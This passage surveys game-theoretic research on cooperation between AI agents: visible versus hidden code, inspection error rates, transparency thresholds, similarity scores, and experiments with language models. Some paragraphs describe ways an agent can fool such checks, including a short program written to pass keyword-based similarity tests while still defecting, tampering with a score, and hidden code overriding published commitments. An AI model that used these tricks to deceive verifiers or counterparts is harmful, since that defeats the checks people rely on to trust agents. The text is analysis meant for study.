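This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving to climate is the cooperative action. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that CliqueBot would be little use here because each fund's system may contain code specific to its own causes.

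Suppose instead that each fund divides its program into a visible part, which the other fund's program can read in full, and a hidden part, which it can't read at all. The hidden part might contain the fund's methods for assessing charities, or information about its donors. Whether the funds can cooperate depends on how the two parts fit together. In case A, the visible part gets its decision from the hidden part:

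```
recipient = hidden_part(other fund's visible part)
pay 10,000 dollars to recipient
```

If both hidden parts choose climate, each fund gets 40. But the first fund could replace its hidden part with one that always chooses its own town. The visible lines would stay the same, so the second fund's program would receive the same input and still give to climate. The first fund would get 50 and the second 20. The second fund could gain by making the same change, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Choosing at random wouldn't help either, because every visible part of this kind can be paired with a hidden part that always chooses the town.

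Publishing more code of the same kind wouldn't change this. Even if the funds revealed ten thousand lines that handle records, messages and scheduling, the recipient would still depend on a part that nobody outside the fund can see.

In case B, the visible part makes the final decision:

```
if the other fund's visible part is identical to this one:
    choice = hidden_part("climate")
    if choice is not on the published climate list:
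        choice = first charity on the list
    pay 10,000 dollars to choice
otherwise:
    pay 10,000 dollars to hidden_part("any cause")
```

Suppose both funds use these lines, and each hidden part picks the fund's own town when the visible part allows "any cause". The visible parts match, so both funds give to climate and get 40. If the first fund changes its hidden part, it can choose a different climate charity but can't send the money to its town. If it changes the visible lines, the texts no longer match, so the second fund gives to its own town and the first gets at most 30. Neither fund gains by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

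The last line keeps the code that responds to a mismatch hidden, but this does no harm. A fund that can't rely on the other does best by giving to its own town, so the other fund has good reason to expect that response.

Only the visible lines have to match, so the funds can use different models and methods for everything else. Howard similarly proposed comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, but his programs could also read the rest of the code. The visible lines also don't have to fix the exact action. Here the hidden part can choose any of the listed charities, because the other fund is equally happy with all of them.

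In Duclaux and colleagues' terms, the two cases differ in whether the remaining candidate programs act alike. In case B, the observer's belief may be spread over an enormous number of programs, one for each possible hidden part, but all of them give to climate when the visible parts match. A threshold vote would therefore favour cooperation even with α at 1. In case A, an observer might narrow the candidates down to two programs and still not know where the money will go.

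Whether cooperation is possible therefore depends on whether the visible part limits what the program can do, and the amount of visible code is a poor guide to that. Suppose programs have ten yes-or-no settings, which makes 1,024 possible programs, and only one setting affects the action. When that setting is on, the program cooperates if it can see that the other program's setting is also on. When it is off, the program always defects. If the players reveal the other nine settings, only two candidates remain for each program, but neither program can see what it needs to cooperate. If they reveal only the setting that affects the action, 512 candidates remain for each, and two programs with the setting on form a cooperative equilibrium.

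Players could also build up such limits gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss what game theorists call disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. They suggest that AI agents could do this by committing, in turn, to lines of code that rule out particular strategies. The order of the steps matters, because if one player gives up too much too early, the other may have no reason to continue.

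Case B works only if the hidden part cannot override the visible lines. If the hidden part could overwrite the climate list, stop the program before the payment or cancel the payment afterwards, the visible lines would no longer limit the action, and the funds would be back in case A. The same would happen if the command to pay were a hidden routine that could send the money elsewhere. To prevent that, the funds would have to publish the routine too, or use a payment system that neither controls. They would also need attestation that the published lines are the ones running.

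## How much visibility cooperation needs

In the second version of the charitable funds' program, the visible lines determine where the money goes. Evidence about another agent is usually weaker. A test or an audit misses some defectors and occasionally wrongly flags an agent that would have cooperated. Agents can still cooperate despite some of these errors, and for a simple kind of program it is easy to calculate how many.

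### Cooperating unless an alarm sounds

Suppose each player submits an honest program, meaning one that cooperates unless it receives an alarm about the other program. An honest program sets off the alarm with probability *q*, and a program that always defects sets it off with probability *d*. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, which is larger than *c*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, *c* is 1 and *b* is 3.

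If both players submit honest programs, each program cooperates with probability 1 − *q*. Each player receives *b* with that probability and pays *c* with that probability, for an average of (*b* − *c*)(1 − *q*). A player who switches to a program that always defects pays nothing and receives *b* whenever the alarm stays silent, for an average of *b*(1 − *d*). The switch brings no gain if

(*b* − *c*)(1 − *q*) ≥ *b*(1 − *d*),

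which rearranges to

*b*(*d* − *q*) ≥ *c*(1 − *q*).

The left side is what the defector loses by setting off more alarms. The right side is what it saves by never cooperating.

With payoffs of 3 and 1 and no false alarms, *d* must be at least 1/3, so an inspection can miss up to two thirds of defectors and still be good enough. If honest programs set off the alarm 10% of the time, *d* must be at least 0.4, and each player averages 1.8 instead of 2. The two charitable funds need a better inspection, with *d* at least 1/2 without false alarms, because a fund loses 10 by giving to climate and the other gains only 20.

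If defectors and honest programs set off the alarm equally often, the left side is zero and cooperation fails. This includes the case where the alarm always sounds, because then nobody cooperates. The result matches the theorem about undetectable deviations.

Equivalently, the condition holds if a defector passes the inspection at most 1 − *c*/*b* times as often as an honest program, which is two thirds as often with the usual payoffs. A strict inspection can therefore meet the condition even if it rejects most honest programs. If it passes 1% of honest programs and no defectors, two honest programs are still an equilibrium, but they rarely cooperate and each player's average payoff is only 0.02.

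So far the only alternative has been a program that always defects. A program that defects only occasionally may be much harder to catch. If it defects one time in ten, its owner saves a tenth of the cost of cooperating, so with no false alarms, the inspection has to flag the program at least one time in thirty to cancel that saving. An inspection that recognises only persistent defectors would let the occasional defector profit.

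### A first mover whom others see imperfectly

The alarm formula tolerates a good deal of error. This seems to conflict with Bagwell's (1995) *Commitment and observability in games*, which found that a player loses the whole advantage of moving first if the second player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested this claim with a game close to Bagwell's example. A leader chooses S or C. A follower receives a signal of that choice and then also chooses S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

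| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. Without a signal, both therefore play C and the leader gets 3.20. With a perfect signal, the leader can choose S, have the follower match it, and get 4.80.

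Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader will choose S treats a signal of C as an error and plays S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. In the only equilibrium without random choices, both play C and the follower ignores the signal.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out random choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader randomizes and keeps nearly all of the advantage when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time, and a follower who receives a signal of C still plays S about 49% of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower has no reason to prefer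 either reply. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78.

Theory alone doesn't determine which of these equilibria people will reach. Schlag and a co-author (2001) found that almost all of the many models of learning and evolution they applied to the noisy game allow Bagwell's equilibrium, in which the leader has no advantage.

Huck and Müller's students mostly did the opposite of what Bagwell predicted. In each condition, 20 leaders played five rounds, each time with a different follower. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. First-round play with 10% noise looked a little like Bagwell's prediction, but the players moved away from it as they gained experience.

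### Why a program can respond to a doubtful signal

Bagwell's follower decides after the signal arrives and can dismiss it as an error, but a program follows the response its owner chose in advance. It will therefore defect on an alarm even if everyone expects every alarm to be false.

Fixing the response in advance isn't quite enough, because the owner might prefer to submit a program that ignores the signal, as the follower in Huck and Müller's game would. If the leader plays S and the signal is wrong 10% of the time, a program that matches the signal averages 2.24, while one that always plays S gets 2.40. Bagwell's problem would then recur when the follower chooses a program.

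In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an alarm, a player gains nothing by ignoring the alarm when the other player has submitted an honest program. With *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.4, an honest program averages 1.8 against another honest program. A program that always defects also averages 1.8. One that always cooperates averages 1.7, assuming it sets off as many alarms as an honest program, because it lowers its own payoff by cooperating even when an alarm sounds. Unlike Bagwell's follower, who loses by responding to a false alarm, the player here does better by responding.

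The owner must still be unable to overrule the program after the signal arrives. Otherwise, the owner would always do better by defecting, whether or not the alarm had sounded, and the other player would have no reason to cooperate either.

### Contracts and preferences that others sometimes observe

Programs resemble hired agents, and economists have studied how much others need to know about an agent's contract. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when contracts are common knowledge, players can use them to make any Pareto-optimal outcome the unique equilibrium of the delegation game, under a version of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Katz's result about hidden contracts is near the other extreme. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) described in *Unobserved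 Delegation* situations where delegation helps even if nobody else observes it. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the game can repeat, and how likely others are to observe the delegation.

Visible preferences can also serve as commitments. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11. Players who regard all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good have no reason to defect against a cooperator. This commitment still works if opponents are likely enough to observe a change in these preferences. If the probability of observing a change is close to zero, only the Nash equilibria of the base game remain. A player who cooperates in this game gives up 1 and adds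 10 to the other player's payoff, so by the alarm formula a one-in-ten chance of detection would be enough if there were no false alarms.

For visibility to support cooperation, the trait that others observe must be able to change the player's action. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) studied players with visibly distorted beliefs about what their opponents will do. They proved that these distortions leave the equilibrium outcomes unchanged whenever at least one player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player gains nothing there by letting others see such beliefs.

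In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya asked which preferences would survive evolution if people only sometimes observed each other's preferences. According to Pardo (2017) in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, they found that even a very rare signal can destabilise some otherwise stable equilibria, as long as it fully reveals the other person's preferences.

Suppose, for example, that a few newcomers enter a population of defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A newcomer cooperates only when it recognises another newcomer, which happens 1% of the time, and it never mistakes a defector for one. Newcomers average 0.02 against each other and 0 against defectors, while defectors always get 0, so the newcomers spread. The signal works like the strict inspection that passes 1% of honest programs and no defectors. Pardo showed that a signal that carries almost no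 information does not have this effect, however often it arrives. Similarly, under the alarm formula, an inspection that defectors pass nearly as often as honest programs is useless even if the players run it every time.

### Measuring how much a program reveals

An alarm has only two states, whereas the beliefs in Duclaux and colleagues' model can carry any amount of information about which program the other player submitted. To compare different kinds of signal, they define a transparency level *t*, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average:

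*t* = 1 − *H*(*B* | *S*) / log₂ *N*

Here *B* is the opponent's program, *S* is the signal, and *N* is the number of possible programs, all equally likely before the signal. *H*(*B* | *S*) is the average uncertainty about *B* that remains after the signal, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

With eight programs, there are 3 bits of uncertainty at the start. At a level of 0, the signal removes none of it. At a level of two thirds, it removes 2 bits and leaves 1, the uncertainty between two equally likely programs. At a level of 1, the signal identifies the program.

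The measure counts all information about identity equally, whether or not it affects the program's action. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no settings, only one setting affects the action. If the players reveal the other nine, the level is 0.9 but they cannot cooperate. If they reveal only the one that affects the action, the level is 0.1 and they can cooperate.

### The experiments with eight programs

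Duclaux and colleagues tested how cooperation in a library of eight programs changes with the transparency level. They used the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the other program does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does against DefectBot |
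| OBot | Cooperates if the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Cooperates if the other program defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the other program defects against it |

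The researchers used the threshold-vote version of each program, with caution parameter α. The belief gave the highest probability to the actual opponent and less to programs further from it. The researchers measured distance in two ways. Behavioural distance is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program. The researchers could set any transparency level by changing how quickly the probability fell with distance.

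For example, DupocBot and TitForTatBot act differently only against OBot and CupodBot, so their behavioural distance is 2. If each unit of distance divides a candidate's probability by about 2.7, a program facing DupocBot receives a belief with 67% on DupocBot, 9% each on TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, 3% on DefectBot and about 2% on the other three together. A DupocBot that receives this belief would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot. Their combined probability is 77%, so it cooperates if α is 0.7 and defects if α is 0.8.

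The researchers varied the transparency level in steps of 0.01. For each combination of transparency and caution levels, they worked out what every program would do against every other, then computed all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random.

They also used replicator dynamics to simulate which equilibrium a population would reach. This models a large population whose members each run one program and meet at random. The share *x* of a program with average payoff *f* changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *m*), where *m* is the average payoff in the whole population. Programs that do better than average therefore spread, and those that do worse shrink.

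In a population of half DupocBots and half DefectBots under full visibility, a DupocBot gets 2 from other DupocBots and 0 from DefectBots, for an average of 1. A DefectBot always gets 0. The population average is 0.5, so DupocBot spreads. The model resembles a market in which owners gradually copy the programs that have earned more, without anyone reasoning about the game.

Under full visibility, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In 955 of them, the survivors were CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot. CooperateBot has no defences, but it survives because the other two keep defectors from spreading. In the fully cooperative equilibria, it can make up at most two thirds of the population. At that limit, a DefectBot gets 3 from two thirds of its opponents and 0 from the rest, so it averages 2, the same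 as everyone else. The remaining third of opponents always catch a defector, which matches the one third that the alarm formula gave for the case where every opponent catches a defector a third of the time.

### The thresholds

With partial visibility, full cooperation appeared suddenly at a particular transparency level. Duclaux and colleagues give these thresholds for six levels of caution:

| Caution parameter α | Threshold, behavioural signals | Threshold, syntactic signals |
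|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At and above the threshold, full cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below the threshold, no equilibrium has full cooperation, and nearly all the populations ended in mutual defection. For example, with behavioural signals and α at 0.8, every equilibrium at a level of 0.47 is mutual defection, while at 0.48 every population cooperates fully.

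The exceptions are three narrow ranges below the thresholds for behavioural signals: a level of 0.03 with α at 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with α at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with α at 0.9. In these ranges the populations cycle among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without settling, and both players cooperate in about 20% of meetings over the long run. Syntactic signals produce no such ranges.

Some of the thresholds are surprisingly low. A transparency level of 0.14 leaves as much uncertainty as there is among six equally likely programs. The jumps are sharp because a small rise in the transparency level changes every belief slightly but changes an action only if some program's total crosses α. Between crossings, the payoffs and equilibria stay the same.

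The threshold is 1 at full caution because, below full visibility, every belief gives some probability to each of the eight programs. Every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them, so the total probability it gives to programs it would cooperate with stays below 1, and it always defects.

At the same transparency level, the two kinds of signal can lead to opposite results. When transparency is 0.5 and α is 0.8, populations cooperate fully with behavioural signals and defect with syntactic ones. When transparency is 0.4 and α is 0.7, the results are reversed. The transparency level alone therefore doesn't predict cooperation, even within one library and with one rule for acting on beliefs.

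### How far the thresholds can be trusted

The single threshold depends on an unsettled assumption about proofs. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot, and DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove this. But DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because it searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that DefectBot will cooperate and finds none. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that this search fails, and the whole proof would have to fit within the same *k* characters.

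Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof would settle an open problem about how long a formal system's proof that it has no short contradictions must be. Their main results assume that the proof doesn't fit, in which case DupocBot exploits DBot and EBot, which cooperate with it. If the proof does fit, DupocBot cooperates with both. High transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low transparency levels, followed by a gap with none. The researchers therefore don't claim a single threshold in this case.

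The researchers also set the caution parameter to the same value for every program in a run. Owners would each choose their own value, and a mismatch can let one program exploit the other, as with the two DupocBots earlier. The experiments show what a given level of caution requires, but not which level owners would choose.

The choice of programs also affects cooperation. The researchers repeated the analysis with libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs, but only under full visibility. Every sampled population reached full cooperation with the libraries of seven and twelve, and 97.5% did with the library of ten. That library adds a program that defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. Defectors benefit from its cooperation and DupocBot does not, so 23 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended. It is unknown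 how such programs would change the thresholds under partial visibility.

Adding a different program to the library, one that cooperates if the most probable candidate is a copy of itself and defects otherwise, would remove the thresholds altogether. No two of the eight programs are at distance zero from each other by either measure, so at any transparency level above 0 the belief gives the actual opponent the highest probability, if only slightly. The voting programs make poor use of this because they add up probabilities without checking which candidate is most probable. Two copies of the new program would recognise each other and cooperate, and any player who switched to another program would meet defection, so the two copies would be an equilibrium even at a transparency level of 0.01.

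This program needs exact probabilities, which a real agent judging another from a few tests or a short description would rarely have. Random errors would sometimes put the wrong candidate first, so the program's owner would again need the alarm formula, comparing how often a defector passes for a copy with how often a real copy is recognized as one.

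## When agents see only how similar they are

To cooperate only with its own copies, a program needs no more than a single number measuring how much it differs from its counterpart. This number would also let a program cooperate with near copies, which CliqueBot can't do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse, Conitzer and Foerster study games in which a program receives only this number.

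Each player submits a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in the base game from a score for how similar the two players' policies are. The paper calls this score "diff", and a higher score means the policies are less similar. Each player gets a score from the comparison, but the scores may contain random errors, so the two players' scores may differ. Each policy then chooses an action using its own score. The players can't change their policies once they are compared, but they know in advance that the policy they submit will affect both scores.

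### Threshold policies

A threshold policy takes one action if the score is at or below a fixed threshold and another if it is above. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the useful kind cooperates at or below the threshold and defects above it, so the threshold alone describes the policy. An agent with a higher threshold tolerates more difference.

In the paper's main example, players can submit only policies of this kind. The score is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error. The error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two players' errors are independent.

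Suppose the first player submits a threshold of 1/2 and the second submits 3/4, so the distance is 1/4. The first player's policy cooperates if 1/4 plus the error is at most 1/2, which happens with probability 1/4. The second player's policy cooperates if 1/4 plus the error is at most 3/4, which happens with probability 1/2. With the usual payoffs, the first player averages 1.25 and the second 0.25. The first player gets a higher payoff than the second but would have done better with a threshold of 3/4, because both policies would then have cooperated three quarters of the time, for an average of 1.5 each.

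If both players submit a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the score never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2. The table shows what happens if one player submits something else while the other stays at 1.

| Threshold submitted | Own cooperation | Other's cooperation | Own average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
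| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If a player lowers its threshold by 0.1, its policy becomes stricter and its score also rises by 0.1, so its cooperation falls by 20 percentage points. The other player's policy is just as strict as before, but its score also rises by 0.1, so its cooperation falls by 10 points. The first player gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.3 because the other cooperates less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it increases the distance and gains the player nothing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1.

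More generally, a player who lowers their threshold reduces their own cooperation twice as fast as the other player's, so the equilibrium holds if cooperation gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. The two charitable funds are exactly at this limit, so a fund that lowered its threshold slightly would neither gain nor lose.

Full cooperation is only one of the equilibria. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium if both players submit it. If both submit 1/2, for example, both policies cooperate half the time. Both policies defect when both thresholds are 0 or less.

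The size of the errors makes no difference. If they ranged up to 10 instead of 1, the players could submit thresholds of 10 and still cooperate fully. But their distribution matters. If errors have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, only a policy that always cooperates can guarantee cooperation, and a player facing such a policy would do better to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the benefit is exactly twice the cost, normally distributed errors allow cooperation at most half the time.

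### What a suitable score can support

Their folk theorem applies to any two-player base game. For a given outcome, there is a score that makes it an equilibrium outcome if and only if the outcome is individually rational. Tennenholtz found the same set of equilibrium outcomes for programs that read each other's full code.

The proof needs a score with only two values and no errors. Each player's policy plays its part in the chosen outcome if the score is 0, and holds down the other player's payoff if the score is 1. The score is 0 when the players submit exactly this pair of policies and 1 otherwise, so if only one player switches, the other's policy punishes them.

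The result depends almost entirely on the word "suitable". The score in the proof is a test for one pair of policies chosen in advance, and it need not measure similarity in any ordinary sense. For example, in one lopsided outcome, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. The score that supports this outcome must be 0 for two policies that behave differently, and it can be 1 for two identical copies of either policy.

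In Tennenholtz's construction, the programs themselves compare their texts. Here, whoever computes the score has to compare the policies and must also know which outcome the players are aiming for. The theorem shows that a single bit of information about its counterpart can be enough for an agent if someone else has examined both policies and chosen the right bit. It doesn't show that any score available in practice would be enough.

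### Equal payoffs in the best equilibrium

A score that does measure similarity allows fewer outcomes, which turns out to be an advantage. The paper's uniqueness theorem assumes the following:

- The game is the same from both players' positions, and each action adds fixed amounts to the two payoffs, whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.
- No policy gets a lower score against a given policy than an exact copy of it does.
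- Swapping the two policies, or the two players who receive the scores, makes no difference.
- A high score reveals nothing about the other policy's action, because a player can choose any action and still look as different as possible.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one of them and at least as good for the other.

The lopsided outcome isn't an equilibrium because the player who always cooperates, and averages only 0.5, would do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Copies get the lowest scores, and under these conditions an equilibrium policy cooperates at least as much at low scores as at high ones. Both copies would therefore cooperate at least half the time, and each player would get a payoff of at least 1.

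Under full visibility, two players who both want to cooperate may still disagree about the terms. By the uniqueness theorem, any equilibrium that is best for one player is also best for the other, so this conflict doesn't arise. The players can still end up in a worse equilibrium, such as mutual defection.

The conditions are necessary. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators must also decide who gets 3 and who gets 1. Similarity can make them cooperate, but both ways of dividing the payoffs remain equilibria. The result also fails when the players have unequal information. Suppose only one player's score is sometimes wrong when the policies are identical. That player's policy will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, so the player with worse information gets more.

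### Learning to use the score

The threshold example is simple enough to solve by hand. To test whether learning algorithms could find such equilibria in a harder game, the researchers built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is itself difficult. Each action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. One fixed function represents cooperation and another represents defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions are to these two. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5.

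Each policy was a neural network with 8,964 parameters, which was very small even by 2023 standards. The score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise. The networks trained in turns, each adjusting its parameters to raise its own payoff while the other stayed fixed.

In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. Cooperation is worthwhile only against a policy that already responds to similarity, so neither network would gain by starting to cooperate.

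In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against exact copies of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate at low scores and defect at high ones. When pairs of these networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as the uniqueness theorem would suggest.

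The networks cooperated almost fully after the separate training, but soon cooperated less once each pursued its own payoff. Training against random opponents may be poor preparation, since a network that can tell random opponents from copies may still fail to recognise an opponent that has learned to defect. The researchers also tried LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. LOLA sometimes led to cooperation without the separate training, but this depended heavily on the random starting point.

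### Language models with a similarity score

Language models can respond to a similarity score without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score between 0% and 100%, with higher scores meaning greater similarity, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

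Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random at every score.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, and some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would choose the same action. Kundu and colleagues turned this into an equilibrium concept. A player considering a switch to another action assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability *s* and will otherwise keep its current action. With the usual payoffs, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 3(1 − *s*), which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation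 if *s* is at least one third. In the game the models played, this threshold is one half, so most of them were somewhat more cautious than the theory requires.

This reasoning is controversial because the score is already fixed when the model chooses. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it favours cooperating with a close enough copy. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and since defecting doesn't cause the other player to defect, it recommends defecting at any score. The games with threshold policies avoid this dispute because the owner chooses a policy before anyone computes the score, and a more selfish policy does cause the other side to cooperate less.

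A model that cooperates when similarity scores are high is safe for its owner only if the other agent can't get a high score and then defect.

### Who computes the score

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants the agents to cooperate could supply the similarity score. The mediator would need enough access to compare the policies, so two companies that won't show each other their code would have to trust a third party with it. The researchers also imagine agents that can see they come from the same code base, which requires no mediator but reveals less about what the agents will do.

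Kundu and colleagues tried a method that needs only black-box access. They gave models questions from existing tests and usually measured similarity as the share of questions on which two models agreed. How often the models cooperated depended heavily on the test. They often agreed about moral dilemmas and personality questions, and they mostly cooperated when shown those scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they rarely agreed, and the low scores led them to defect almost every time. Nobody has shown which of these tests, if any, predicts how a model will treat its counterpart.

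The researchers also let each model judge for itself how similar the other model was, based on that model's answers and explanations. The models gave high similarity scores even on Humanity's Last Exam, and the scores depended more on the judge than on the model being judged.

Models can also trust a similarity score from an outside source too much. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the researchers told them the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, with some exceptions when the score was 100%. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a psychology experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

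The similarity-based programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could read the other program's full code and had to judge the similarity themselves. The prompt suggested simple checks, such as counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear, or trusting very short programs. Anyone who knew of these checks could write a short program that has the right word counts but still defects. The high rate of cooperation between two programs written from the same prompt therefore doesn't show that such checks would work against an opponent trying to exploit them.

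The same weakness affects any feature that players can change without changing their policy, such as an arbitrary number attached to each program. Defectors can copy the number, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In simulated populations, some cooperation can survive for a while, because programs with a new number may cooperate among themselves and spread until defectors copy it. By then, another group may have formed.

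A score based on behaviour is harder to manipulate, but a player can still look for changes that affect the game and barely change the score. If a test covers 100 situations and only one resembles the actual game, a policy that defects in that one can still match a cooperative policy in the other 99.

Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a version of this problem with policies that cooperate less as the score rises. Suppose errors range up to 0.1, and the probability of cooperation falls steadily from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 0.2. The comparison averages the difference between the two policies' behaviour over all scores from 0 to *K*. Two such policies form an equilibrium only if the benefit of cooperation is at least 1 + 2*K* times its cost. With the usual payoffs, *K* can be at most 1. If *K* is larger, a player gains by defecting more at the low scores that occur in the game and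 leaving the rest of the policy unchanged.

A player who always defects might also tamper with the score directly by forcing the other player's score to 0. If failed attempts leave no trace, this has the same effect as an inspection that misses some defectors. With the usual payoffs, tampering therefore benefits the player only if more than two thirds of attempts succeed.

### Shared ancestry as evidence

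A model's family is easier to find out than its behaviour, but two models from the same family may not be similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models from the same family were usually more alike, but the least similar of all 276 pairs was the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which scored 0.106.

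The researchers then had every pair play four games that reward cooperation. Internal similarity predicted success better than whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, split text into units the same way, or were close in size. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, predicted earnings rose by 30 to 35% as similarity went from 0 to 1. The players did not see the similarity measure, so the result suggests that similar models work together more easily, but it does not show that they would cooperate because of a similarity score.

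Agents from the same model can also have different owners and instructions. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. If an owner can add an instruction to defect without changing the model's name, an agent that sees only the name cannot detect the change. Shared ancestry may therefore be reasonable evidence of how two agents usually behave, but it cannot by itself make cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

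### Telling models that they face a copy

Models also respond inconsistently to being told they face a copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so a player gets back 0.8 points for each point they contribute. The researchers told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself.

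The claim changed average contributions by as much as 4 points. Three of the four models usually contributed less to a supposed copy when told to put the common good first, and more when told to maximise their own payoff. The effects were much smaller and partly different with reworded instructions and no reminders of who the opponent was. In a further study with groups of four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 was told to favour the common good and contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it knew it faced copies. In the original two-player study, it had contributed less in that situation.

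One possible explanation is that models' cooperation depends less on whether their counterpart is a copy than on whether they expect it to reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite experiments by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who told models whether their counterpart would reach the same conclusion and found that cooperation depended on this expectation rather than on whether the two were the same model.

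In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate the possible reasons for cooperating with a copy. In a simulated economy, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 chose between options that gave different numbers of credits to themselves and another agent. Some options caused one of the agents to run out of credits and shut down.

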